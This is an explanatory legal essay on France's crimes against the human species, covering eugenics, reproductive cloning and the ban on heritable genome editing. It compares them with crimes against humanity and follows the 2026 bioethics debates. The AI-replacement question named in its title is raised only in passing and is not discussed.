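# Crimes against the human species: laws that protect humanity's genetic integrity, and whether they reach replacement by AI

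## What does it mean for a law to protect the human species?

In 2004 the French parliament added crimes against the human species to the Penal Code. The category covers eugenic practices that organise the selection of persons, and reproductive cloning, which means causing the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. A few other legal texts also aim to protect the human species. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, bans changes to the genes that children inherit. A UNESCO declaration of the same year describes the human genome as a shared heritage, and several states have outlawed gene-edited babies or mixtures of human and animal.

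Laws that protect the human species are unusual, because most criminal law protects particular people from violence, theft or fraud, or protects the state and its institutions. The drafters of these laws did not have in mind whether the laws would apply if AI systems, or descendants very unlike us, took humanity's place. The answer could depend on whether a law protects a gene pool or a community of people.

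### A crime without an obvious victim

Legal theorists use the term "protected interest" for the good that a criminal prohibition exists to defend. In an assault, that interest is the bodily safety of the person attacked, and the victim is easy to identify.

Suppose that a woman in France asks a doctor to clone her. The doctor is competent, and the child grows up healthy and glad to be alive. The doctor still faces thirty years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million under Article 214-2 of the Penal Code (Legifrance, *Code pénal*, 2019). The article does not mention risk. Cloning a person would at present be dangerous, and danger to a child is an ordinary reason to ban something, but the offence would remain even if the risk fell to zero.

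The most likely victim of cloning is the cloned child. Bioy (2015), in *The use of the notion of humanity in French Law*, reads the ban as mainly a defence of the clone's dignity, and notes that the thirty-year time limit for prosecution starts only when the clone comes of age. That rule makes most sense if legislators had an injured child in mind. Yet the child would not exist without the crime, so it is hard to show that the crime left the child worse off. Sharing a genome is not an injury in itself either, since identical twins share one. CCNE's *Reply to the President of the French Republic* (1997), from France's national ethics committee, calls it a grave confusion to equate genetic identity with personal identity. The committee still condemned cloning because it makes a person into an instrument, an objection that concerns the child, and because it upsets the human condition, an objection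 that concerns everybody.

Gómez Lanz (2023), in *The Attack on the Protected Legal Interest*, describes a long dispute over whether the law can protect an interest that belongs to everybody. Liberal theorists accept collective interests only where they trace back to individuals. Road safety qualifies because it protects the people whom bad drivers would hit. Communitarian theorists accept collective interests in their own right. The species fits the communitarian account better, because one healthy clone endangers no one and has no measurable effect on the gene pool of eight billion people. A liberal could reply that cloning on a vast scale would do damage. That would make cloning what Gómez Lanz calls a cumulative offence, in which individually trivial acts are dangerous only when added together. He thinks such offences stretch the harm principle to an extreme.

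Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar question in 2008 about a law that punishes sex between brothers and sisters. Most German criminal lawyers expected the court to strike it down, because they thought it enforced a taboo rather than protecting an interest. The court upheld the law and left the legislature to choose which interests to protect. In *The Constitutional Deficiencies of the German Rechtsgutslehre*, Stuckenberg (2013) thinks the court defended the incest ban exceptionally poorly but treated the theory of legal goods correctly. He argues that calling something a "legal good" only means that a legislature has decided to value it, and provides no way to test whether it should have.

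His point is hard to answer. The French crime can still be valid without an identifiable victim, and French courts never adopted the German doctrine anyway. But merely naming the species as the protected interest does not justify the crime. One has to ask what the legislators valued, and their vocabulary makes that hard to determine.

### Three things called humanity

French has one word, *humanité*, where English has at least five: humanity, humanness, humaneness, humankind and mankind. Bioy traces much of the confusion in French law to this. Three meanings matter for a law that claims to protect humanity, and they are easiest to tell apart by asking what would damage each.

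The *biological species* is Homo sapiens, a lineage with a gene pool. Heritable genetic changes alter it, but a massacre, however terrible, may leave it almost unchanged.

The *collective* is all human beings, present and future. Extinction would destroy it even if no one had altered a gene, and one well-made genetic edit would not harm it. International lawyers often use this meaning. Le Bris (2018), in *L'humanité, victime ou promesse d'un destin commun ?*, examines humanity as the victim of environmental destruction, which has little to do with genetics. Delmas-Marty, in *Le relatif et l'universel*, her 2003 lectures at the Collège de France, argued that humanity can become a workable legal category only if it includes the whole chain of generations.

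The *quality of being human* belongs to each person and is the reason others owe them respect. Degrading a single person can violate it, even if that person consents. Bioy's example is the French dwarf-tossing case, in which the authorities stopped a show although the man customers threw had agreed to it and wanted the work. The show harmed neither the species nor the collective.

French lawmakers have mixed these meanings from the start. Article 16-4 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1994, opens by banning harm to "l'intégrité de l'espèce humaine", which French Business Law's *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code* translates as "the integrity of the human species". Even Bioy, a specialist in this distinction, slips and translates it as "the integrity of humanity". The official commentary on the 1994 penal provisions, which Paris's public hospital group republished in AP-HP's *Circulaire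 du 19 janvier 1995* (1995), placed the offence of eugenics under the inviolability of the human body, which protects each individual, but the offence sat in a section of the Penal Code headed "protection of the human species". France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, also tied the integrity of the species to the dignity of the person when it examined the 1994 laws.

These laws can be understood reasonably well as protecting human biology in order to protect human dignity. Bioy and Delmas-Marty both distrust this approach. Delmas-Marty warned that a separate crime against the species risks splitting our biological evolution from the moral and cultural learning that also made us human. Bioy goes further and denies that the species exists from a biological perspective, citing the dispute between "essentialists", for whom species are real kinds, and "nominalists", for whom they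 are conventional groupings. That goes too far, because biologists who disagree about what a species is can still easily recognise a living human. His doubt about the species' *integrity* is much stronger, because human populations vary and mutate all the time, so there is no reference genome from which every departure counts as damage.

### The biology the laws assume

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters, and nearly every cell contains a copy. Somatic cells are ordinary body cells, such as blood, liver or skin cells. If doctors edit them to treat a patient, the patient's children don't inherit the change. The germline consists of eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them, and it passes DNA to the next generation.

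Embryo editing reaches the germline because it happens so early in development. A technician uses a molecular tool to cut the DNA at a chosen point and remove, insert or rewrite a stretch of it. If the embryo becomes a child, most or all of the child's cells carry the change, including the eggs or sperm. The child's descendants may inherit it, which is why the practice is called heritable genome editing.

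Cloning does not edit DNA. In the usual method, a scientist takes the nucleus of a somatic cell, which holds almost all of the cell's DNA, and puts it into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. IEB's *Réflexions sur le clonage humain* describes the other method, which is to split an early embryo. This method relies on the ability of early embryonic cells to form a complete individual, which also produces twins in nature.

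Cloning is a peculiar attack on a species, since it adds no new gene variant to the human gene pool. Bioy suggests that eugenic selection and cloning both replace chance in sexual reproduction with someone's decision. If he is right, the French laws against them protect the role of chance in reproduction more than any particular genome.

A chimera has cells from two or more embryos or species, and each cell keeps its own genome. In a hybrid, such as a mule, every cell combines the genetic material of two species. French Business Law's *Article L2151-2 of the French Public Health Code* contains a ban on adding cells from other species to a human embryo. That wording describes making a chimera, but not fertilising a human egg with animal sperm, which would produce a hybrid.

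### What each kind of text can do to the doctor in Lyon

Recommendation 934, *Genetic engineering* (1982), is the oldest of these texts and among the weakest. It was adopted on 26 January 1982 by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. The Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. It read two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights as protecting life and dignity, and derived from them a right to inherit genes that nobody has "artificially changed". It asked governments to add this right to the Convention. It also wanted to allow gene therapy, with a list of serious diseases that doctors might properly treat.

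The Assembly's inference is weak. Article 3 of the Convention, one of the two articles it relied on, prohibits torture and degrading treatment and does not mention dignity. Everyone inherits some new mutations, so the claim depends entirely on the word "artificially". The right, if there is one, belongs to the individual who inherits, so the recommendation was not yet a law protecting the species.

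A recommendation is only a request, so our doctor in Lyon could have safely ignored Recommendation 934. Two months after it was issued, a British MP asked whether his government would support it, and the minister replied that it was "still under consideration" (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 29 March 1982 vol 21 c20W*, 1982). Governments never added the right to the Convention.

A declaration has more prestige but no more legal force. States adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* at UNESCO as a set of principles. It is soft law, which means it does not bind them as a treaty would, and it sets no penalties.

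A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. France signed the Oviedo Convention on 4 April 1997, but its parliament did not authorise ratification until fourteen years later, in the statute excerpted in mafr.fr's *Loi du 7 juillet 2011 relative à la bioéthique* (2011). Even then the treaty works mainly through national law, so if the doctor goes to prison, it will be under a French statute.

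According to Bioy, the Constitutional Council's 1994 decision gave constitutional value to the dignity of the person, but left the integrity of the species as a principle of ordinary legislation. Parliament could therefore loosen the species rule by passing another law, as long as that law respected the dignity of the person.

The Civil Code applies directly to the doctor. A civil court can refuse to enforce a cloning contract, order the clinic to stop, or award damages, but a prison sentence requires the Penal Code. A ministerial reply in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, states that the Civil Code forbids reproductive cloning and that the criminal law imposes the thirty-year prison term and the fine.

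### Strict construction

The Civil Code is broader than the Penal Code, however. It forbids any harm to the integrity of the species, which could cover almost anything. The Penal Code's only crimes against the species are eugenic selection, cloning, and joining a group that prepares either one. A prosecutor cannot use the Civil Code's broad wording to fill the gap, because courts may not extend a criminal law by analogy to acts it does not name, a rule called strict construction. In the English version at Legislationline, Article 111-3 of the Penal Code bars punishment for a serious offence unless statute defines its elements, and Article 111-4 reads "Criminal legislation is to be construed strictly."

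French judges apply the rule of strict construction even when sympathy favours a broader reading. In 2001 the full bench of the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, considered whether a driver could be guilty of the involuntary homicide of an unborn child after a collision in which the pregnant mother lost the child. The advocate general, who advises the court, observed that many lower courts and most legal scholars had said yes. CJFA (2019), a Franco-German law centre, reproduces his opinion in its teaching materials. The court disagreed with him because the offence was the killing of "another" person, and strict construction did not allow judges to extend that word to a child not yet born.

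If courts could not read "another" to include a fetus, they will not read "eugenic practice" to include any future act that someone considers a threat to the species. Judges have more freedom with civil rules, constitutions and treaties, which they often interpret in light of their purpose, so arguments by analogy have their best chance outside criminal law.

### The main dates

- **1982:** the Council of Europe's Assembly adopts Recommendation 934.
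- **1994:** France writes the integrity of the human species into its Civil Code and makes organised eugenics a crime.
- **1997:** European states open the Oviedo Convention for signature in April, and UNESCO adopts its genome declaration in November.
- **2004:** France creates the crimes against the human species.
- **2018:** the first gene-edited babies are born, in China.
- **2026:** Japan legislates against gene-edited babies.

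## What does France punish as a crime against the human species?

France punishes both organised eugenics and reproductive cloning with up to thirty years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. Both crimes are in the first title of the Penal Code's book on offences against people, alongside genocide and the other crimes against humanity. Parliament put them there in 2004, having classed eugenics as a public health offence in 1994.

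### The wording of the two crimes

Article 214-1 covers eugenics. The prosecution must prove that the accused put a eugenic practice into effect and that the practice tended towards organising the selection of persons. The article does not define "eugenic", and that word and "organising" cause most of the difficulty in applying it.

Article 214-2, on cloning, is more precise. It punishes an intervention "with the aim of creating a child genetically identical to another person", as translated in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code*. The crime consists of the intervention and its purpose, so a doctor who implants a cloned embryo is guilty even if the pregnancy fails. A scientist who clones an embryo only to study it does not commit this crime, but the work is still illegal because the bioethics law bans all cloning, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's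 *Ce que prévoit la loi de bioéthique*.

A defence lawyer could argue over the words "genetically identical". A clone made by moving a nucleus into a donor's egg also gets a small amount of DNA from that egg, so it does not exactly match the original person. A court would probably reject this defence, because accepting it would mean the article covered almost nothing. The case would be harder if the doctor also edited a few genes in the cloned embryo before implanting it. The doctor would never have aimed at an identical child, and a court that had already overlooked the egg's DNA would have no obvious limit on how much more difference to overlook.

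### Why preparing a clone together can cost more than making one alone

Under Article 214-3, the maximum sentence rises to life imprisonment when an organised gang commits either crime. Article 214-4 provides the same sentence for joining a group that prepares one of these crimes, if at least one concrete act shows the preparation.

Oddly, two people who merely prepare to clone someone together risk a life sentence, while a doctor who actually does it alone risks thirty years in prison. This makes some sense if Parliament mainly feared organised programmes. It matters in practice because cloning takes both laboratory and clinical skills, which makes it hard to do alone. If our doctor in Lyon had help from an embryologist who knew the purpose, a prosecutor could charge both under the article that carries the life sentence.

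Articles 215-1 to 215-4, as Parliament enacted them in 2004, set rules common to these crimes. Courts can take away offenders' civic rights, bar them from a profession, and exclude them from France if they are foreign. Companies can also be guilty, and under the general rule in French criminal law their maximum fine is five times an individual's, which here would be €37.5 million. The time limit for prosecution starts running when the clone turns eighteen, so the doctor could be prosecuted until the clone was forty-eight.

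### Clients, promoters and clinics abroad

The Penal Code also punishes people who help or encourage a cloner. Article 511-1 sets a maximum of ten years in prison and a €150,000 fine for letting one's own cells or gametes be taken for reproductive cloning. The French justice minister explained the offence this way in October 2004, in a reply published as Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, which gives its common nickname as "client-clonage". The offence therefore applies to a woman who asks a doctor to clone her and lets someone take a sample of her skin. French Business Law's *Article L2163-2 of the French Public Health Code* translates it as "the taking of cells or gametes", which sounds like something a laboratory does.

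Article 511-1-2 punishes propaganda or advertising for eugenics or reproductive cloning, in any medium. This is a broad restriction on speech. It clearly covers a clinic's advertisement, but "propaganda" could also include a campaigner's argument for legalising cloning, and courts would have to decide how to tell argument from propaganda.

Parliament anticipated that people would go abroad for cloning. The minister explained that when a French citizen commits a serious crime in another country, French prosecutors do not need a complaint from that country or proof that the act is illegal there. Article 511-1-1 applies the same rule to clients who give their cells for cloning, and extends it to anyone who habitually lives in France. A Frenchwoman who gives her cells in a country that permits cloning could face prosecution when she comes home.

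The rule for propaganda is weaker. If a French citizen promotes cloning abroad, prosecutors can act only if the other country also punishes it, and only after a complaint from a victim or an official report from that country. The minister thought prosecutors could still prosecute the author of a website that people can read in France.

French law probably does not apply to a foreign doctor who clones a foreign client abroad. Article 113-7 of the Penal Code (Legifrance) extends French law to serious crimes committed abroad against French victims. But the clone does not exist when the doctor acts, and the client has consented, so a French victim is hard to identify.

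### From 1994 to the cloning scare

Parliament first made eugenics a crime in July 1994, with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. It put the offence in the fifth book of the Penal Code, which covers the more technical offences, according to the official circular republished by AP-HP. The same chapter covered selling organs and breaking the anonymity of sperm donors. It did not make cloning a separate crime, and no one had yet cloned a mammal from an adult cell.

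That changed with Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in 1997. In December 2002, a company called Clonaid claimed that a cloned human baby had been born, but it never produced evidence. Clonaid was linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity and sees cloning as a route to eternal life.

If the claim had been true, French prosecutors could have used only the eugenics offence of 1994, which punishes organising the selection of persons and fits a single cloned baby poorly. The law of 6 August 2004 created a specific crime of cloning. It also raised the maximum sentence for eugenics to thirty years and placed both crimes next to the crimes against humanity in the penal code.

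Later that month a deputy, Georges Fenech, asked the justice minister how he would use the new law against sect-like movements whose doctrine rested on these practices. Fenech did not name the Raelians, but the description fits them. The minister replied that the law could not apply retroactively. Prosecutors would have to show that a movement had companies or laboratories, and that these were still operating or trying to, for example by recruiting egg or sperm donors. Then everyone involved could face charges, from the scientists to the people who supplied the cells. He promised strict enforcement if such evidence appeared.

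No trial seems to have followed, and no one seems to have been convicted of either crime since. That may be because the law deters people, or only because nobody in France has been able to clone a human being. Without cases, judges have not had to interpret Article 214-1.

### When does choosing become eugenics?

The best guide to those words is the circular in which the justice ministry explained the 1994 offence to prosecutors. The ministry wrote that the practice must be eugenic, meaning that it tends to improve the genetic characteristics of the human species, and must also tend towards organising the selection of persons. It noted that genetic engineering can meet the first condition by altering germ cells. But it wrote that Parliament did not intend to ban gene therapy for hereditary diseases, and that the target was "une entreprise globale", a general undertaking to improve the human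 race through selection.

On this reading, the crime requires a plan that reaches beyond one family. Officials who sterilised people with hereditary illnesses to improve the population would commit it, but a couple who declined to implant an embryo with cystic fibrosis would not.

The rules on embryo screening support this reading. The 1994 laws allowed doctors to test embryos before implantation when a couple was very likely to have a child with an incurable genetic disease. The ministry said the strict conditions were meant to prevent a slide into eugenics. Yet a doctor who broke them faced two years in prison, while the crime of eugenics carried twenty. Parliament would have had little reason to create the lesser offence if the crime of eugenics already covered the same conduct.

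Disputes over embryo screening are still decided without recourse to the crimes against the species. Gènéthique's *Le Conseil d'Etat confirme l'illégalité d'un essai sur le DPI-A* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that a clinical trial of chromosome testing on embryos was illegal. As an administrative court, it can rule a trial unlawful but cannot convict a researcher of eugenics.

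The crime does not cover abortion after a diagnosis of disability either. French law permits it, and doing what a statute authorises is not an offence. Each woman also decides for herself, and nobody coordinates the decisions.

Article 214-1 requires someone to have put into effect a practice that tends to organise selection, so if selection results only from many couples' private choices, there is no one to charge. Critics of screening object that thousands of separate choices can change who is born as surely as a plan would. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026), the deputy Jérôme End asked whether detecting more diseases in embryos would lead to an ever more eugenic society. This worry is reasonable, and a good reason to debate the screening rules.

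It is also unclear whether "persons" includes embryos. The 1994 laws did not define the embryo's legal status, and the Court of Cassation later refused to treat an unborn child as "another" person in the law of homicide. If judges took the same view here, Article 214-1 would cover schemes to select among living people, such as by deciding who may have children, but not the selection of embryos on any scale. That seems too narrow, since the ministry had reproductive technology in mind when it explained the offence. A court could avoid this result by holding that whoever selects embryos also selects the persons who will later be born.

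### The four rules of Article 16-4

Article 16-4 of the Civil Code opens with a broad ban on harming the integrity of the human species, without defining what counts as harm. The ban probably serves mainly as a principle for interpreting the more specific rules that follow.

The next two sentences prohibit the same eugenic practices and cloning that the Penal Code punishes.

The article ends with a ban on transforming genetic characteristics "with the aim of modifying the person's descendants" (translation by French Business Law). This is the French rule against heritable genome editing, and it applies only when changing descendants is the aim. If gene therapy for a blood disease accidentally altered a patient's sperm, the doctor would not have broken the rule.

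The law's wording is harder to apply to an edited embryo. The doctor could say that the aim was to cure the future child, and that any effect on the child's descendants was a side effect. The natural reply is that "the person" means the parent, whose descendant the doctor has deliberately modified. This reading is better because the doctor's defence would apply to almost every edited baby.

The sentence also exempts research into preventing, diagnosing and treating diseases. Even if read generously, this exception doesn't allow a clinical trial that ends in the birth of an edited child, because other rules forbid it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that researchers may not transfer embryos to a womb after studying them and must end the embryos' development by the fourteenth day. It also reports that the law forbids modifying an embryo intended for implantation.

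### Dignity and the Constitutional Council

The president of the National Assembly and sixty deputies asked the Constitutional Council to examine the bioethics laws before they took effect in 1994. In Decision 94-343/344 DC of 27 July, the Council gave constitutional value to human dignity, which it described as protection against every form of enslavement and degradation. It then listed several principles in the laws that help to secure this dignity, including the primacy of the person, the inviolability of the human body and the integrity of the human species.

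Because of that link, someone who challenged a new law before the Council would have to show both that it permitted a change to the human gene pool and that the change degraded someone.

That would be difficult in the most sympathetic cases, because removing a mutation that kills children does not obviously degrade those children. Eugenic selection fits the reasoning better, because it ranks people by their genes. Cloning does too, at least for those who agree with France's ethics committee that it turns the child into an instrument.

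The Council was also reluctant to overrule Parliament on scientific questions. The 1994 laws provided for destroying some surplus embryos after five years. According to the circular, the Council said it was not its place to question this choice in light of the knowledge and techniques of the time. A future Parliament that allowed some forms of embryo editing could expect similar restraint, although France would still have its treaty obligations.

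### What would happen to a doctor who edited an embryo?

Suppose our doctor in Lyon removes a disease-causing mutation from an embryo, and a healthy girl is born. The doctor has broken Article 16-4 but has committed no crime against the human species, because the doctor has not cloned anyone and treating one family is not organising the selection of persons.

It is strange that France leaves gene editing out of its crimes against the human species, because it changes the species' genes more directly than any other technique that Article 16-4 prohibits. Editing can introduce a new variant that spreads through later generations, while cloning copies genes that already exist.

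The most likely explanation is timing. In 1994 nobody could edit an embryo with any precision, and in 2004 legislators were reacting to claims about cloning. The molecular tools that made embryo editing practical came about a decade later.

The doctor could still go to prison, but probably for a lesser offence. The laws of 1994 set a maximum of seven years and 700,000 francs for experimenting on an embryo outside the legal conditions, and five years for using assisted reproduction for a purpose the law did not allow. The first offence seems the closest fit, which suggests a maximum of about seven years, against thirty for cloning. This is only an inference from related offences, because the species crimes set no penalty for heritable editing and French courts have not had such a case. A doctor on trial might argue, with some justification, that treating an embryo is not experimenting on it.

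A eugenics charge becomes more plausible as the scale of editing grows. A company that edited thousands of embryos to make children taller or more intelligent would be practising eugenics in the circular's sense, since it would aim to improve genetic characteristics, and the circular specifically mentions altering germ cells. The company would reply that it changes embryos and does not select persons. But a clinic would probably edit several embryos for each couple and implant the one with the best result. That involves selection, and a company that made it standard procedure would have organised it. A conviction seems possible, but strict construction would give the company a real chance of acquittal.

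### The revision expected in 2028

France has revised its bioethics law four times since 1994, in 2004, 2011, 2013 and 2021, according to *Compte rendu n° 227* (2026) from OPECST, the parliamentary office that evaluates science and technology. The 2021 law requires Parliament to examine the subject again within seven years.

Preparations began in earnest in 2026. The national ethics committee, CCNE, ran six months of public debates, and its summary in July made no recommendations, according to Vidal's *L'heure de la synthèse des Etats généraux de la bioéthique* (2026). Participants were divided over assisted reproduction, and many feared a "logique de sélection" (logic of selection). In June, Leseul, Berthet and colleagues published Parliament's own evaluation, *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026). Its six main subjects include embryo research and genetic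 testing, but not the crimes against the human species.

Heritable editing has come up little in the debate so far. At the hearing in June, the deputy Théo Bernhardt asked Jean-François Delfraissy, the president of CCNE, how the law could allow progress in editing for serious genetic diseases without opening the way to eugenics. Delfraissy's recorded answers did not address the question. He did say that dignity and the committee's other main values remain essential, and then asked whether that makes them untouchable.

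His committee had already asked a similar question about the germline. CCNE's *Avis 138* (2024), an opinion on the meaning of eugenics, quotes a 2020 opinion in which the committee asked whether every modification of the germline genome was still unacceptable, given the prospect of treating serious and incurable diseases. Inf'OGM, an outlet critical of genetic engineering, fears that the answer will change. It accepts that French law offers protection for now, but points to preparatory documents for the bioethics law that discuss France's competitiveness.

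Delfraissy regards genetic testing before conception as the hardest question. A couple with no family history of disease could have their genomes sequenced, learn they both carry a risky variant, and ask for in vitro fertilisation and embryo screening. In 1995, the justice ministry relied on the fact that screening was exceptional as the safeguard, but it would stop being exceptional if many couples did this.

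Parliament began reconsidering screening before 2028. In late 2026 the National Assembly voted by 121 to 26, on first reading, to allow testing of embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes, mainly after repeated miscarriages or failed implantations. Boursorama's *Pour éviter des fausses couches, l'Assemblée autorise des tests sur les embryons* reports that the test is already legal in Belgium, Spain and Italy. The bill would also let the government open the test to women above an age it sets by decree, no lower than thirty-five. The health minister preferred a limited trial, and some deputies wanted to wait for CCNE's opinion.

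Anne-Laure Blin, a deputy from the right-wing party Les Républicains, accused the bill of having eugenic aims. Constance de Pélichy, who presented it, answered that doctors could still transfer any embryo and would use the test only to choose which to transfer first. Opponents also worry that clinics will discard viable embryos, because some embryos contain both normal and abnormal cells. All of this is far from what Article 214-1 punishes, as the justice ministry explained it, because the test is meant to spare women miscarriages, not to improve the species, and a statute would authorise it. The bill still needs the Senate's approval, and de Pélichy hopes it will become law before Parliament suspends its work at the end of February 2027.

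## How does a crime against the human species differ from a crime against humanity?

The French Penal Code puts the two categories side by side, but only a crime against humanity requires an attack on a civilian population. A crime against the human species need not involve any violence. A doctor who clones one willing client, for example, commits a crime against the species but not a crime against humanity.

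### What article 7 requires

The main international definition of crimes against humanity is in article 7 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The article lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, enslavement, torture, sexual violence and persecution (International Criminal Court, 2021). The last kind is open-ended, covering other inhumane acts of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health.

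Each of these acts is a crime against humanity only if the accused commits it as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. An "attack" means that people commit such acts repeatedly, in line with the policy of a state or an organisation. A single murder qualifies if it is part of such an attack.

The accused must also know about the attack. Under the International Criminal Court's guide to the offences, *Elementi del crimine* (2000), prosecutors do not have to show that he knew all the attack's characteristics or the precise details of the plan. The guide also requires judges to construe article 7 strictly, in a passage that appears in vLex's *Article 7 Crimes against humanity*. So an international prosecutor faces the same obstacle as a French one.

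### What did the Nazi crimes violate?

The Allies put crimes against humanity into the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal in 1945 to try the leaders of Nazi Germany. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt observed in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book about the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, that this was the only new crime in the charter. The judges made little use of the charge, and Delmas-Marty (2008), in *Vers une communauté de valeurs*, recalls that one of them, Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, was pleased to see it disappear during the trial.

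Arendt thought the judges in Jerusalem had also missed what was new about Auschwitz. They treated it as the worst pogrom in Jewish history, but she believed it differed from earlier massacres in nature as well as gravity. She contrasted genocide with a state's expulsion of a minority, which she saw as an offence against other nations because they have to take in the refugees. Genocide, she wrote, is "an attack upon human diversity as such". She considered diversity part of the "human status" and thought the word "humanity" would mean nothing without it.

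Hannah Arendt thought that human beings exist only as many different people and peoples. A government that decides which of them may live on the earth attacks that condition, so it wrongs the survivors as well as the dead. *International Law and Human Plurality in the Shadow of Totalitarianism* (2016) argues that she went further than Raphael Lemkin, the Polish lawyer who coined the word "genocide", because she condemned genocide as a crime against the human condition itself.

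Arendt's argument applies only partly to cloning and eugenics. Both replace human variety with someone's plan, but she was writing about a state that murdered people for belonging to a group, whereas a doctor who clones a client creates a new person.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came close to her view in 1996, when it sentenced Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had taken part in the Srebrenica massacre. It held that whoever commits a crime against humanity attacks humanity through the individual, and that the crime is distinct because humanity is its victim. Fierens (2003), in *L'inexistence sociale et le droit*, objects that this makes the harm too collective, because the crime also dehumanises a particular person. He counts at least six international definitions of the crime since 1945 and complains that none explains what "humanity" means.

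### The two categories compared

| | Crime against humanity (Rome Statute) | Crime against the human species (France) |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim** | Civilians, and in the Erdemović judgment humanity as well | No identifiable victim needed; arguably the clone or the species |
| **Act** | Murder, enslavement, torture and the other acts on the list | A eugenic practice that tends to organise the selection of persons, or an intervention to create a clone |
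| **Context** | A widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in line with a state's or organisation's policy | For eugenics, organised selection; for cloning, none |
| **Mental element** | Intent to commit the act, and knowledge of the attack | For eugenics, intent to carry out the practice; for cloning, the aim of creating a genetically identical child |
| **Consent** | Rarely arises, because most of the acts involve force | No defence, and a client who gives her cells commits an offence herself |
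| **Protected interest** | The life, liberty and dignity of persons; for Arendt, human diversity | The integrity of the species, which the Constitutional Council ties to dignity |
| **Court** | National courts, or the International Criminal Court if they cannot or will not act | French courts |

The categories overlap when a state practises eugenics by force. Article 7 lists enforced sterilisation, so a government that sterilised thousands of people with hereditary illnesses could be guilty of a crime against humanity as well as the French crime of eugenics. If it aimed to destroy an ethnic or religious group by preventing births, it would be committing genocide. Article 7 also covers forced pregnancy, which might apply to a regime that confined women and made them carry clones. The prosecution would have to prove that the regime meant to change a population's ethnic make-up or commit other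 grave violations of international law.

The species crimes therefore add little to international law against coercive programmes like these. Their distinctive use is to prosecute people who act with everyone's consent, perhaps only once and without causing any suffering.

### Singularity and equal membership

Delmas-Marty would have preferred a single category. She thought the list of crimes against humanity had grown without anyone explaining what its items had in common. International lawmakers had added torture, rape and enforced disappearance, and judges had begun to count the destruction of cultural property as a form of persecution. She found this somewhat "incantatoire" (incantatory), as if naming more crimes would make the law stronger.

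Her own explanation rests on two principles, that each human being is singular and that all belong equally to the human community. Exterminating a group violates singularity because it reduces the victims to a racial, ethnic or genetic category, and discrimination violates equal membership because it treats some people as less than full members.

She then extended both principles to biotechnology. Cloning violates singularity by manufacturing genetically identical people. Eugenics violates equal membership if it creates "sur-hommes" (superhumans), and so does crossing humans with other species if it creates "sous-hommes" (subhumans). All of these would be crimes against humanity under her definition, so France would not need a separate crime against the species.

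Identical twins are a problem for her account of cloning because it needs a kind of singularity that twins have and clones lack. The philosopher Hans Jonas suggested one in the 1970s, in a passage quoted in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002). He wrote that a clone knows too much about himself, and other people know too much about him, because someone has already lived with his genes. Jonas thought this takes away his freedom to discover who he is. Twins avoid this because they grow up at the same time. Jonas's worry is serious, but it depends on the clone and his family believing that genes determine how a life will go. A family that didn't believe this could spare the child much of the harm.

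Equal membership is a better basis for her extension, because creating people to rank above or below everyone else resembles the racial hierarchies that the law already condemns. The wrong would be a scheme to make some people count for more than others. A prosecutor would have to prove that such a scheme existed, since the birth of a child with unusual abilities is not a crime in itself.

Delmas-Marty also kept the requirement that the conduct be systematic or widespread. Under her definition, our doctor in Lyon, who clones one client, would not commit a crime against humanity. If France had adopted that definition in place of the species crimes, it would not have covered a lone cloner of the kind that alarmed legislators after the Clonaid announcement.

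### Does the word "species" do any work?

Bioy recalls that the people who first campaigned to make cloning a crime wanted it to count as a crime against humanity. They used "humanity" to mean the "human family" of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a moral and political community. Parliament instead chose "species", a term from the natural sciences. Bioy thinks this made a political choice look scientific, because biologists dispute what a species is.

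He thinks both French crimes defend chance in reproduction, which he calls a false criterion for being human. Chance does not explain why human beings have dignity. He quotes an earlier remark by Delmas-Marty that protecting humanity starts with separating "the human rights man and the biological man". The species crimes do the opposite by invoking biological man to protect the man of human rights.

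Bioy regards this as a late form of genetic determinism. For centuries people recognised a human being by the face or by birth from a woman, not by the genome. The change would worry him because, if the law locates humanity in DNA, a person with an unusual genome may seem less human. Eugenicists have always reasoned in a similar way.

Part of Bioy's objection also applies to crimes against humanity. Fierens points out that they seem to presuppose a humanity that exists apart from individual people, which a nominalist would deny. Courts have still been able to try these crimes, because they only need to decide whether the accused committed a listed act in the required context. A French judge could likewise convict a cloner without deciding what a species is. Bioy's argument therefore leaves crimes against the human species workable, but without a convincing account of why species membership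 should matter.

The alternative he prefers, the UNESCO declaration, still relies partly on biology. It states that the genome "underlies the fundamental unity of all members of the human family", which uses the moral term "family" but grounds the family's unity in its genes.

### Why Parliament created a separate crime

The French foreign ministry gave the best defence of Parliament's choice in June 2003, in reply to Jean-Pierre Brard, a deputy in the Communist group. Brard wanted France to propose adding reproductive cloning to article 7 of the Rome Statute. His first question, *Question écrite n° 10620*, lapsed without an answer after he submitted it in January, and he asked again in April in *Question écrite n° 17056*.

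The ministry agreed that cloning violates human dignity and in that respect resembles a crime against humanity. But it said a new category was needed because cloning is not a "massive and systematic" attack on a population. The Rome Statute requires a widespread *or* systematic attack. The ministry's wording is closer to the French Penal Code of the time, which, as Fierens quotes it, punished the "massive and systematic" practice of executions, abductions, torture and inhumane acts. The error does not affect the conclusion, since one doctor treating one patient is neither a widespread nor a systematic attack.

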